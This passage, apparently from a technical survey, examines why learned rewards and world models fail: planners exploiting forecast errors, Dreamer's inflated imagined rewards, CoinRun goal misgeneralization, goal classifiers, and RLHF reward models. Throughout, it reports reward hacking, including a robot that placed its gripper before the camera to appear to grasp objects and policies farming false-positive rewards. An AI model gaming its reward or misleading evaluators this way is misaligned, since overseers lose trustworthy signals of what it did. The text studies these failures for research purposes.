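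With the check, success on Wall rose from 39% to 76%, and the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 10%. Success on Cube rose from 64% to 79%. The largest gain was for MPPI with JEPA-WM on Wall, from 56% to 94%. Success on Reacher rose only from 37% to 41%, perhaps because the effects of joint torques do not simply add up over a block. Planners that already had low adversarial rates did not improve significantly, and success with JEPA-WM on Push-T fell from 67% to 52%.

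The embedding reward did not change when the planner began avoiding inconsistent forecasts, so on Wall it was good enough to select a successful plan for most problems once the planner avoided them.

### How much of the Wall failure came from bad data

The Wall failures came from faulty position records in the training data, which show the agent moving half as far as it does in the frames. DINO-WM learned both the recorded and the visible rates of movement, so it predicted only half the change in position that an action causes. Its error on validation data looked normal, but the mistake led the planner to choose actions that were too large.

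When Tian and colleagues continued the model's training on positions corrected with the simulator, success rose to 82% and the adversarial rate fell to 5%. With positions read from the frames, the rates were 85% and 3%. They also repeated the extra training with the original positions. In a test on 50 problems, this gave 42% success, compared with 84% for corrected positions. The improvement therefore came from correcting the positions, with very little from the extra training alone.

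The released model failed on 61% of the Wall problems and the model corrected with the simulator failed on 18%, so the faulty positions explain about 43 of the 61 percentage points. The rest could come from other forecasting errors, an incomplete search or the embedding reward. The main failure is a dynamics error caused by bad data. The latent distance rose on the frames that the agent actually reached, but that result is for the median plan, so the embedding reward may still have been wrong in some cases.

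The causes on Cube and Reacher are less clear, because nobody has found a similar fault in their data. Better average accuracy may not be enough. On TwoRoom, updating some of LeWM's internal statistics cut its validation loss from 0.066 to 0.012, yet its adversarial rate rose slightly, from 7% to 10%. Another common remedy is to combine several models, but on Wall, penalising plans on which five predictors disagreed raised success only to 61%. Predictors trained on the same faulty data can all make the same mistake.

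### How Dreamer and MuZero learn to predict reward

Unlike the planners that Tian and colleagues tested, agents in the Dreamer and MuZero families have a trained reward predictor. In a simulator, the program that runs the task supplies the predictor's labels.

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, studied the recurrent state space model, the world model used by Dreamer agents before Dreamer 4. Its encoder infers the latent state zₜ from the previous state, the last action and the new frame oₜ. A transition model forecasts zₜ without the frame. A decoder reconstructs the frame from zₜ, and the reward head predicts the reward rₜ from it. All four parts train together to maximise the average of

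log p(oₜ | zₜ) + log p(rₜ | zₜ) − KL(inferred zₜ ‖ forecast zₜ),

summed over time. The first term is high when the decoder reconstructs the frame well, and the second when the head gives a high probability to the reward the agent received. The last term is a penalty for differences between the state inferred with the frame and the state forecast without it.

The policy then trains on imagined futures, in which the transition model runs without new frames. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard formula for the return that the policy tries to raise,

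Vₜ = r̂ₜ + γ [(1 − λ) v(zₜ₊₁) + λ Vₜ₊₁],

where r̂ₜ is the head's predicted reward, v is a learned estimate of future reward, γ is the discount factor and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that is unrelated to the λ of the round-trip check. Expanding the formula shows that a reward k steps ahead has a weight of (γλ)ᵏ. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, a false reward ten steps into an imagined future still counts for 54% of its size. The estimate v learns from imagined returns too, so it can pass the error on to states even further back.

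*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) describes a reproduction of Dreamer 4 in which the reward head sorts possible rewards into 255 bins and covers eight steps at a time. The head also receives a text description of the task. It has access to all of the world model's internal state, but the model's forecasts cannot use the head's inputs, so the same world model can serve many tasks with a different reward for each.

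Some designers leave the world model fixed and add the reward afterwards. *Dream to Remember* (2026) trains robot policies in imagined futures. A small goal classifier scores these futures from the latent states of a frozen encoder. An imagined attempt ends when the classifier's confidence in success exceeds 90%, so the policy cannot keep collecting reward for a finished task. The researchers did not train a reward model for a second, larger world model because they judged its forecasts too inaccurate for training a policy.

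MuZero, which matched a superhuman program at Go, chess and shogi, has no decoder. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) describes MuZero's three functions. The first encodes the current observation as a latent state. The second predicts the next latent state and a reward from a latent state and an action. The third outputs a policy and a value (an estimate of future reward) for any latent state. MuZero uses these functions to search a tree of possible action sequences.

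Its training loss is the sum of the errors in predicted reward, value and policy. As *Self-Consistent Models and Values* (2021) points out, no term applies to the latent states themselves. The targets for value are also built from rewards,

rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿv,

where v is the agent's own estimate for the state n steps ahead. A Dreamer encoder has to keep enough information to reconstruct the picture, whether or not it affects the reward. MuZero's encoder can discard the colour of a cup if colour never affects the score, so a head added later to reward fetching only red cups might not work.

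### Where predicted reward fails

*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) found that some agents earned high rewards even though their latent forecasts were wrong within a few steps. It measured the forecasts against the states that the encoder inferred from the frames that followed. The paper suggests that the policy and value networks may learn to compensate for the errors. A high score from a Dreamer agent is therefore weak evidence that its imagined rewards are accurate. A system like LeWorldModel has no policy or value networks, because it trains its model first and then plans with it.

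Berger and colleagues compared imagined rewards with the rewards the simulator gave. They trained agents on four simulated movement tasks, such as making a two-legged figure run, with five training runs per task. For each run, they started 1,000 imagined futures of 50 steps from randomly chosen states and had the simulator carry out the same actions. The reward head systematically predicted more reward than the simulator gave. When the model updated its latent state with each new frame and predicted only one step ahead, its reward predictions were accurate.

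To check the imagined futures, Berger and colleagues trained another decoder to read body positions from the latent state. The imagined body moved further and further from the simulated one. The imagined states remained stable but drifted towards situations that were common in the training data, which for a trained runner probably means running well. Five models trained to forecast the next latent state disagreed at first about unfamiliar starting states, but soon agreed again while the error in body position kept growing. Checking whether the models agreed therefore failed to reveal the growing error here too.

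This pattern fits a dynamics error, because the head was accurate for states based on recent frames and the imagined body was in the wrong position. However, the head may also have overrated some of the imagined states. These tasks calculate reward from the body's position and movement, so the experimenters could separate the two errors by decoding each imagined body state, calculating its true reward and comparing that with the head's prediction. Errors in the decoder would limit the precision of this test.

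Imagined rewards are not always too high. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and real returns on Acrobot Swingup, in which the agent must swing a two-part pendulum upright. The paper suggests that short forecasts and replanning at every step kept errors small. The test covered one task, with three training runs and ten attempts per run.

Older studies of MuZero found a related problem in its latent states. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) used recorded sequences of play to compare the latent states encoded from each real frame with those the model forecast from the first frame alone. *UniZero* (2024) cites this comparison as evidence that the two can diverge when nothing in training makes them match. The model may still predict reward correctly from its own forecasts, because it is trained to do so. But a head fitted later to the encoded states could give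 wrong answers on the forecast states, even if both contain the relevant information.

The 2021 study also compared MuZero's latent space with the true state space in MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. In the true state space, positions and speeds with low value often lie next to ones with high value, presumably because a slightly faster car gets over the top. An embedding reward based on distance in that space could be almost as high for a failing car as for one at its goal.

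### The coin in CoinRun

An agent can also learn the wrong goal when every reward it receives is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) gives the best-known example. In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent runs past obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the coin was elsewhere in testing, the agent often still avoided the obstacles but ran past the coin to the end. Moving the coin in even a small share of the training levels made this much less common.

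Later work found that a few informative levels do not always help. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) used a maze in which the reward is a piece of cheese. In most training levels the cheese is in the top-left corner, so going to the corner and going to the cheese earn the same reward. The training set is a mixture,

(1 − α) × levels with cheese in the corner + α × levels with cheese elsewhere,

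where α is the share of levels that can distinguish the two goals. In one set of experiments, the second kind of level placed the cheese somewhere in a square region next to the corner, and the experimenters varied the region's size. They then tested agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Agents that trained on random draws from the mixture did badly for every size of region.

Other training methods choose levels by regret, the difference between the best possible reward and the reward the agent gets. An agent that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when the cheese is far away. In the experiments, these methods therefore gave the agent a larger share of levels in which its goal was wrong, and in some cases it learned to go to the cheese. They can do this only if the designers' level generator sometimes produces such levels.

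CoinRun shows the agent only the part of the level around it, so a distant coin is out of view. But the coin is on screen when the agent passes close to it, so missing sensor data can't explain the agent's behavior in those cases. The agent's latent state may still not have recorded where the coin was, because while the coin was always at the end of the level, an encoder could ignore it without reducing the agent's reward. Retraining succeeded, but the encoder was learning at the same time as the rest of the network and may have started to represent the coin only then. An engineer could test whether the encoder already represented the coin before retraining by freezing the encoder of an agent that runs past the coin and training a new head to locate it.

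Other explanations are easier to exclude. The agent had no world model, so it made no forecasts that could be wrong. The coin is a well-defined object, and the game's program records whether the agent has reached it.

By the definitions used here, CoinRun is an estimation error if the encoder kept the coin's position and a case of missing information if it did not. It resembles an ambiguous pointer because two goals fit every reward in the original training levels, but the designers could make levels that separate the goals, and the game would reward the agent correctly in them. The SmartVault is different because people cannot correctly label the cases that would separate the direct translator from the human simulator.

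### Experiments on a changing ontology

De Blanc asked what should happen to an agent's goal when the agent replaces its model of the world. To test this directly, researchers would give an agent a goal, change its ontology and observe what it pursues before it receives any new rewards. No published experiment appears to have done this with a learned world model.

*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) comes close. Its system plays ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. A language model writes Python programs based on the pictures and rewards it receives. These programs identify objects, predict what each action does and predict the reward. The predicted reward depends on the system's current guess at the goal, such as "every square has its required colour". Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.4% on the benchmark's measure of efficiency with this method, compared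 with 1.5% on its own.

The system's ontology changes as it plays. In one of Courtis and colleagues' illustrations, a player presses "right" ten times but moves only six of those times. The games involve no chance, so the mixed result suggests that the model is missing a distinction. A new property, whether there is a wall to the player's right, separates the two outcomes completely. The system measures its uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 1, after adding one imaginary observation of each outcome. With only these two outcomes, the new property reduces uncertainty from 0.98 to 0.59, and more observations would reduce it further.

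The system revises its guess at the goal along with its objects, and accepts a new version only if that version reproduces the recorded rewards. In one game, it guessed that filling three cups would win, but dropped the guess when it filled them and got no reward. Revising the goal this way is like fitting a new reward head after retraining an encoder. The system can learn the goal from the game's rewards, so it does not have to preserve the old goal when its objects change.

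Courtis and colleagues also changed the rules of a game while keeping its goal the same, for example by making sliding doors move at right angles to their old direction. The full system changed about 5 lines of code on average, while a version restricted to one large function changed 314. These tests measured predictions and the size of the repairs, but not whether an agent with the repaired model still pursued the goal.

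Other experiments meet only part of what de Blanc's question requires. In *MapShift*, Sinha lets an agent explore an environment without reward, changes the environment's layout or behaviour, and then tests planning. The agent therefore has no earlier goal to carry over. Other experiments move an agent from a two-dimensional world to a three-dimensional one. This probably forces a change of ontology, but these experiments measure only how much the earlier learning helps.

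A reward computed from a learned representation can drift as the representation changes, even if the answer being scored stays the same. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trains language models with an extra reward that a function Φ computes from embeddings of the prompt and the answer. If changing an embedding by d can change Φ by at most L × d, the reward for an unchanged answer can drift by at most L times the drift in its embedding. With a frozen encoder, both drifts are zero. When the embeddings came from the model being trained, the variance of Φ's output over 1,000 steps was 43 times higher than with a frozen encoder, and the final model won 87.1% of comparisons on a standard test instead of 90.8%. The lower score shows that the changing embeddings did some harm, but it doesn't show whether Φ began to reward something else.

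The missing experiment could use two encoders that process the same recorded scenes, one with colour images only and one with depth as well. The experimenters would fit a reward head r to the first encoder, then train a map φ to predict the first encoder's latent state from the second's, z. The new reward, r(φ(z)), would be the learned equivalent of de Blanc's U ∘ φ and would need no new labels. A robot would plan with the second encoder's model, and the simulator would count how often it actually grasped the cup. If the first encoder gives real grasps and hovering grippers the same latent state, φ will map both to that state, and the new reward will not distinguish them even though the new model can.

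The experimenters would have to choose test cases carefully, because some, such as diamonds made of carbon-14, have no correct answer. The essay *how toy models of ontology changes can be misleading* makes the same point about carbon-13, but suggests that more complicated examples can contain more information, such as the agent's larger purpose in making diamonds. A first experiment could avoid the difficulty by using ontology changes for which people agree on the correct answer, as they would about the right end of de Blanc's longer corridor.

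### Failures that simulators leave out

The simulator failures with the clearest causes mostly come from ordinary errors in a forecast or in what an agent learned from its rewards. The evidence is strongest for Wall, where correcting the data removed most of the failures. It is weaker for the imagined rewards in Dreamer, because nobody has tested whether correcting the forecasts makes the rewards accurate. For CoinRun, it is still unknown whether the agent's latent state included the coin.

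These experiments are poor evidence about how often concept mismatches occur elsewhere. In most of them, a program that reads the true state supplies the reward or decides what counts as success, so no labeller can mistake a hovering gripper for a grasp. The designers also choose goals that a program can check, which excludes most cases where people would disagree about the label.

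## Robot studies of goal classifiers and embedding rewards

Robot studies often use rewards based on camera images and people's judgments, and they show how policies exploit such rewards. But trials on a physical robot are slow, so researchers run few of them, and often no sensor records where the objects are. Singh and colleagues tested each trained policy ten times on a real arm. A policy that succeeds 74% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding in all ten trials, so a perfect score still leaves some doubt about how reliable the policy is.

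Most of the other studies used simulated robot arms, and a few used games. The fixes that worked are useful evidence about what caused the failures. A failure was an estimation error if adding correct labels fixed it, but not if only a new sensor or encoder did.

### States that the classifier never saw

The simplest way to build a goal classifier, which roboticists also call a success detector, is to train it before the policy. The designers collect pictures of success and get examples of failure by letting the robot move at random. But random movement reaches only a small part of the possible states, so the policy can later find and exploit states outside that part that the classifier wrongly accepts.

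In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) proposed a remedy called VICE, which retrains the classifier throughout policy training. In each round, the current policy acts for a while, the classifier learns to tell the states the policy visited from the examples of success, and the policy then trains on the updated classifier's reward.

A standard result about classifiers explains why this helps. Suppose the classifier trains on equal numbers of success examples and policy states. Let p_E(s) be how often state s occurs among the examples, and p_A(s) how often it occurs among the policy's states. The output that minimises the cross-entropy loss is

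D(s) = p_E(s) / (p_E(s) + p_A(s)).

A state that the classifier wrongly accepts does not occur among the examples, so p_E(s) is zero, and the optimal classifier outputs zero there once the policy visits it. A real success does occur among the examples, so the optimal output stays above zero, and it equals one half when the policy visits the state as often as it appears in the examples. The policy therefore loses the reward for false successes but keeps some reward for real ones.

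The formula applies to the classifier's input. If that input is only an image, and a hovering gripper produces the same image as a real grasp, then that image is among the examples of success. No amount of retraining on the policy's own states can then teach the classifier to distinguish hovering from grasping.

VICE's classifier also takes the policy's actions into account. It has the fixed form D = p(s, a) / (p(s, a) + π(a | s)), where p(s, a) is a learned score for how typical the state and action are of success, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a. The reward is

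log D − log(1 − D) = log p(s, a) − log π(a | s),

because dividing D by 1 − D leaves p(s, a) / π(a | s). The second term gives more reward for actions that the policy rarely takes, which keeps its behaviour varied.

Fu and colleagues tested VICE on three simulated tasks. In Maze, a small mass has to reach a goal, and the classifier is given an overhead view of the maze. In Ant, a four-legged robot crawls to a point 3 metres away. In Pusher, an arm pushes a cylinder to a target. The table gives the average final distance to the goal over five runs.

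| Task | Success examples | Classifier trained in advance | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ant | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pusher | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

Ant is the most informative case. The robot's observations include its own coordinates, so the classifier had all the information it needed to compute the intended reward. The classifier trained in advance still failed. VICE used the same inputs but also trained on the policy's own states, nearly all of which were correctly labelled as failures early in training. The original failure was therefore an estimation error.

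But the distances do not directly measure how accurate the classifiers were. In Ant and Pusher, VICE did better than a reward that the simulator computed from the true state. That reward is never wrong, but it stays at zero until the robot happens to reach the goal, whereas a classifier's output can rise before then. Some of VICE's advantage over the earlier classifier may also come from a smoother reward.

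Results also depend on how the policy uses the classifier's output. The distances in the table come from policies that tried to make success likely at every time step. Fu and colleagues also trained policies to make success likely at least once, which has probability

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_T),

where pₜ is the classifier's output at step t. This often describes a task better, since a robot usually needs to reach its goal only once. But it treats each step as a separate chance. If a classifier gives a hovering gripper a 10% probability of success, then 50 steps of hovering count as a 99.5% probability of having succeeded, although the gripper is empty throughout. VICE would lower the 10% by retraining, but a fixed classifier would not. With this objective, the classifier trained in advance left the ant 3.93 metres from its goal on average, further away than it started.

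### Asking a person about selected states

On a real robot, VICE needs many examples of success and labels the policy's own successes as failures. Singh and colleagues addressed both problems by having the robot query a person about whether selected camera images showed success.

Their robot was a Sawyer arm that received only 84-by-84-pixel colour images. It had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box, or put a book into an empty slot on a shelf. For each task, a person provided 80 pictures of the completed task. Training took between 90 minutes and four hours, and the person labelled fewer than one in 200 of the robot's time steps. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

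| Task | Questions asked | Classifier trained in advance | With questions only | With the policy's states only | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | 25 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Cloth | 50 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Book | 75 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |

The question counts apply only to the versions that asked questions. In the combined version, only a "yes" answer changes the training data, because the policy's states already count as failures. For the mug, at most 25 extra pictures of success therefore raised the result from 0% to 100%. The camera and network design stayed the same, so the images contained the information the task required.

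This is good evidence that the fault lay in training rather than in the sensors, but it doesn't show which part of the network was wrong. The classifier's lower layers were trained along with the rest, so the new labels may have corrected only the final readout or may have taught the encoder to keep information it had been discarding.

Singh and colleagues also tried asking about the states where the classifier was least certain, a common rule for choosing what to label. This worked less well than asking about the highest-rated states, so the most harmful errors were probably confident ones.

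In one of their comparisons, the robot failed at a version of the cloth task in a way that labels could not have fixed. It was given only the position of its own hand, and the reward was the hand's closeness to a goal position. The robot moved its hand straight there and left the cloth undraped. The hand can be in the same position whether the cloth is draped or crumpled, so no function of that position can determine whether the task is done. Adding a camera supplied the missing information and fixed the failure. The camera helped the policy as well as the reward, but the reward was certainly at fault, because the robot had already reached the rewarded position without finishing the task.

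Experiments with people comparing video clips also show the value of collecting labels while the policy trains. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a reward model on choices between clips one or two seconds long. If R₁ and R₂ are the model's total rewards for the two clips, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

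exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

When one option's reward is one unit higher than another's, the model predicts a 73% probability that a person will prefer it. Training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the choices people made.

In one set of tests, a program used the true reward to make the choices, so every label was correct. When all the labels came from the start of training, the results were poor. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. Collecting labels throughout training prevented this. The labels were correct in both versions but covered different states, so the failure was an estimation error.

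### A gripper that only seemed to hold the object

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which describes joint work with DeepMind, reports that a robot in the same project was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object instead. To the people comparing clips, it appeared to be holding the object. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge, and reports that this dealt with the problem.

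Whether more labels from the same camera could have helped depends partly on the reward model's input, which the post does not state. The post mentions tests only on simulated robots and Atari games, and a simulated robot's reward model need not receive the video that people watch. The post's handwritten reward for another robot uses height and speeds from a list of numbers.

If the reward model for grasping received the positions of the gripper and the object as numbers, it could have distinguished a real grasp from an apparent one, and only the labels were wrong. More labels from people watching the same video would have repeated the mistake, as in the invented example of the 100 overlapping frames. On this assumption, the failure was an ambiguous pointer, and the white lines fixed it by correcting the labels.

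If the reward model received the video instead, it may have lacked the same depth information that the people lacked. The failure would then have come from missing information, and the white lines would have added information to the picture, much as a new sensor would.

It is also possible that the original video contained enough evidence for a careful viewer, since an object in the gripper moves with it while an object behind the gripper stays still. The clips may have been too short to show this. If so, longer clips or better instructions could have produced correct labels from the same camera, and the failure was an estimation error. The post reports no test of this. Estimation error is the least likely of these diagnoses because the repair that worked made depth easier to see, but the evidence does not exclude it.

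### Why false positives do more harm

A false positive is a reward for a state in which the task is not done, such as a hovering gripper. A false negative is a missing reward for a real success. Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, compared the effects of both errors on a robot arm that had to move its hand to a target. They changed the true reward at random, either rewarding some failures or withholding the reward for some successes. The arm still learned the task with a very high rate of false negatives, but its performance fell sharply as the rate of false positives rose.

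Part of the explanation is that failures are far more common than successes early in training. Suppose a robot visits 1,000 states and succeeds in 10 of them. If 10% of failures are rewarded by mistake, the robot gets 99 false rewards and 10 real ones. If instead no failures are rewarded but 90% of successes go unrewarded, it gets about one real reward, so it learns slowly but isn't rewarded for the wrong behavior.

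The random errors in this experiment tend to average out over many visits, whereas a goal classifier usually makes the same mistake on the same input. A policy can therefore keep collecting reward in a state that the classifier wrongly accepts. If the reward is 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.99, staying there forever gives a discounted return of 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, the same as staying at the real goal. If a classifier always rejects half of the successful states, the policy can still get the full reward in the other half.

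Lin and colleagues then designed a reward that should have no false positives. It is positive only if the robot's observation is identical to a picture of the goal. Two camera images almost never match exactly, so the robot would normally get no reward. To fix this, the training procedure changes the goal after the attempt. In about 45% of training examples, it treats the observation the robot reached as the goal, which makes the reward positive. In another 45%, it uses an observation from later in the same attempt, and in the rest it keeps the original goal. Lin and colleagues report that this worked about as well as a reward computed from the true state. They also used it to teach a simulated or real robot to push a rope into a given shape, the kind of task where state estimation is hardest.

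The guarantee depends on Lin and colleagues' stated assumption that each observation corresponds to one true state. A camera that cannot show depth breaks this assumption. If a hovering gripper and a real grasp produce the same image, even an exact match with the goal picture can be a false positive. Their rope task used images with depth, which makes such false positives less likely.

### Discriminators that recognise the demonstrator

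In adversarial imitation, the designers supply expert demonstrations but no success labels. A discriminator network learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's, and the agent gets a high reward when the discriminator classifies its behaviour as the expert's. VICE works in nearly the same way, but its examples show only finished tasks.

The discriminator's labels record whether the expert or the agent produced a frame, not whether the task succeeded. Early in training this hardly matters, because the expert succeeds and the agent fails. As the agent improves, success predicts the labels less well, and the discriminator can reduce its loss only by using other differences between the expert's frames and the agent's.

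Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) observed this on simulated robot arms in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*. For each task, a person controlled the arm to produce 100 demonstrations. One task was to lift a red block. A method that was standard except that it stopped the agent's attempts early earned about 165 of a possible 200 points. When the experimenters added two irrelevant blocks, it earned about 30.

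The discriminator had memorised where the blocks stood at the start of each of the 100 demonstrations. When Żołna and colleagues showed it 25 new demonstrations made the same way, it classified them as the agent's. In another test, they started the agent's attempts from the block positions in the demonstrations, so the discriminator could no longer use those positions to tell the expert from the agent. The arm then learned much better, which confirms that the memorisation had hindered its learning.

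Their remedy uses the first ten frames of each episode. Hardly anything relevant to the task has happened by then, so a discriminator that can tell the expert's early frames from the agent's must be using irrelevant features. Whenever its accuracy on these frames reaches one half, the training procedure reverses the loss on them, which pushes the discriminator to stop using those features. With this change, the arm earned about 180 points despite the extra blocks. The method also worked when the gripper was a different colour in the demonstrations.

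Żołna and colleagues also tried a discriminator made of a very small network on top of a frozen encoder with random weights. It performed better with the extra blocks than the standard discriminator, but still worse than the version with the early-frame remedy. The improvement probably came from the random features, which made the exact block positions harder to read. Keeping less information in the latent state can help when using irrelevant details makes it easier to fit the labels.

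More demonstrations would have made the block positions harder to memorise, so the failure was partly an estimation error. But they would not help if the gripper is dark in every demonstration and light in every attempt, because its colour then predicts the labels perfectly, and better than success does, however many labels there are. The camera images already contain the position of the red block. The designers need labels that mark something other than whether an image came from a demonstration or an attempt, or some other way to indicate which differences do not matter.

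Correct labels do help. Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, studied agents that follow instructions such as "go to the yellow key" in a simple grid world. The standard method failed on all four levels they tried. When they used the environment's true reward to remove the agent's successful attempts from the examples of failure, training needed at least ten times fewer attempts. The rest of the setup stayed the same, so wrong labels had caused much of the standard method's difficulty.

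This result is compatible with Lin and colleagues' finding that false negatives are fairly harmless. They withheld individual rewards at random, and successes still earned more than failures on average. In adversarial imitation, the false negatives are in the discriminator's training data and become more common as the agent improves. They can lower the reward for every success until it is no higher than the reward for failing.

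Designers usually have no true reward with which to filter the data, so the 2020 paper also creates failures artificially, by pairing each recorded attempt with an instruction that it did not carry out. For example, picking up a box is almost certainly a failure if the instruction was to go to a yellow key. But the discriminator then no longer trains on what the agent does under its real instructions, so the agent may find behaviour that the discriminator wrongly accepts. The paper adds a second discriminator to penalise such behaviour. VICE addresses the same difficulty, which is that training on the policy's own states as examples of failure prevents exploitation, but some of those states are successes.

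### Rewards from images and sentences

Singh and colleagues' bookshelf had more than one empty slot, and their classifier learned to accept a book in any of them. An embedding reward based on a single goal picture would be higher for the slot where the picture shows the book. Describing the goal in a sentence, such as "put the book in an empty slot", avoids this problem if a network can compare the sentence with the camera image.

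CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, makes this comparison possible. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder trained together on captioned pictures. Training moves the vectors of a picture and its own caption closer together and moves those of mismatched pairs apart. The embedding reward is the cosine similarity between the encoded instruction and each encoded frame. Other models encode a short video instead of a single frame.

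The captions were not written to judge whether a robot has finished a task, so a high similarity may mean only that the picture and the sentence involve the same objects. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined how often this misleads an agent. Its agents played games instead of controlling robots, and reward models have since become much more capable, but the experiments show clearly how similarity can fail as a reward.

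Researchers fine-tuned the models on expert play, which they labelled with information from the games. They then took matching pairs of behaviour and instruction and made them mismatch by reversing the behaviour, adding "do not" to the instruction, swapping the order of two subtasks, or removing one of them. The models still gave many of the altered pairs high scores. An agent that picks up a tool but never fixes the machine can therefore earn much of the reward for doing both.

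The games included Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player first has to find a key and leave a room. An agent in this game received rewards over large areas of the room, even for falling off cliffs. The next table gives scores for Pixl2R, one of the reward models, which bases its rewards on only the current frame. The agent receives the exploration reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, and this reward does not use language.

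| Rewards added to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Exploration | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity and exploration | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| Corrected similarity | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Corrected similarity and exploration | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

In all three games, agents with the plain similarity reward did worse than agents with no added reward. Huang and colleagues attribute this to false positives. In a separate test with artificial rewards, they either removed the reward from some real subgoals or added small false rewards to part of the map, and the false rewards hurt performance more. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' result, but the comparison between missing and false rewards is uneven, because a map has far more locations than subgoals.

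The agent receives the corrected reward, called BiMI, much less often. Huang and colleagues measure the similarity of pairs known to match and set a threshold that most of these pairs exceed. The agent gets a reward only when its similarity score passes the threshold, and only once for each instruction. They then subtract from the reward how often the model has recently classified that instruction as complete. If the model classifies "climb the ladder" as complete in 40% of time steps, the reward for climbing it falls from 1 to 0.6.

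BiMI did not change the encoders, so any improvement must come from using the same similarity scores better. Combined with the exploration reward, it raised the score in Montezuma's Revenge from 0.176 to 0.267. The similarity scores must therefore have contained some useful information about progress that false positives had obscured in the plain reward. Results in the other games support this less: the combination did only slightly better than exploration alone in Minigrid, and still did much worse than no added reward in Crafter.

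The errors about order probably have several causes. Pixl2R processes one frame at a time, and a single frame often can't show which of two subtasks came first. A model that encodes a whole video could represent the order, but its training may never have required it to. Huang and colleagues describe the altered pairs as unlike the training data, so training on such pairs with correct labels might correct the errors. An engineer could test this by freezing the encoders and fitting a new head to pairs in both orders. If the head failed, the encoders had probably discarded the order.

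Newer success detectors use larger models that judge robot videos directly, but false positives are still common, as *SOLE-R1* reported for general-purpose models. Liang and colleagues' extra cameras are easier to interpret as a fix than BiMI, and because they worked, some of the errors must have come from missing information. Missing information would not explain why most of the systems reported progress when nothing relevant was visible. A system could in principle learn to recognise such frames and withhold judgment, which would make these false reports an estimation error, but those tests did not include retraining.

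### How firmly the repairs identify the failures

Estimation error is the best-supported explanation for the failures in Ant, where the classifier received the robot's coordinates, and in Pong, where a program supplied correct labels. It is also the likely explanation for the failure in Singh and colleagues' mug task, although there were only ten trials and the encoder may have changed along with the readout. The cloth reward based on hand position clearly failed because it lacked information, but an engineer could have predicted that without an experiment.

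The case of the gripper in front of the camera is the best candidate for an ambiguous pointer, but this is uncertain because nobody has reported what the reward model could distinguish. An experimenter could test it in a simulator by recording the true positions, keeping the original camera view, and training two reward models on the same inputs, one with people's labels and one with correct labels based on those positions. If the model trained on correct labels rewarded real grasps and the other did not, this would show that the inputs contained the necessary information and that people's labels had failed to point to it.

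The researchers chose goals with clear conditions, such as a mug standing entirely within a coaster, so none of these studies tests an undefined concept. Christiano, Leike and colleagues suspected that contractors judging the same Atari game were inconsistent with one another, but did not measure whether the inconsistency came from carelessness or from different ideas of good play.

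## Reward models for language models, in experiments and in deployment

Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the chatbot to produce answers the reward model scores highly. Most reward models end in a linear reward head like the one a robot might use, but their latent state represents text instead of a camera image.

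### From a language model to a reward model

A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens and represents each one as a vector of numbers, its hidden state. Normally, the output layer turns the last hidden state into a score for every token that could come next. To make a reward model, engineers replace that layer with a single weight vector w. The reward for an answer is

r = w · h + b,

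where h is the hidden state at the answer's last token. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a public reward model that Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, took apart, h has 4,096 numbers. Training usually adjusts the whole network along with w, so the labels shape the encoder as well as the head.

The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one a rater preferred. The Bradley–Terry model, the rule that Christiano, Leike and colleagues used for video clips, turns two rewards into a probability:

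P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

The loss for a pair is −log P for the answer the rater chose. The constant b cancels, so only differences in reward affect the loss.

A small example shows what one label does. Suppose h has only two numbers, the first higher for correct answers and the second higher for answers that sound confident. (Real hidden states are not this tidy.) Let w = (0.2, 0.4) and b = 0.3. Answer A is correct and confident, with h = (1, 2). Answer B is wrong and hesitant, with h = (0, 1). Then

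r_A = 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 = 1.3
r_B = 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 = 0.7.

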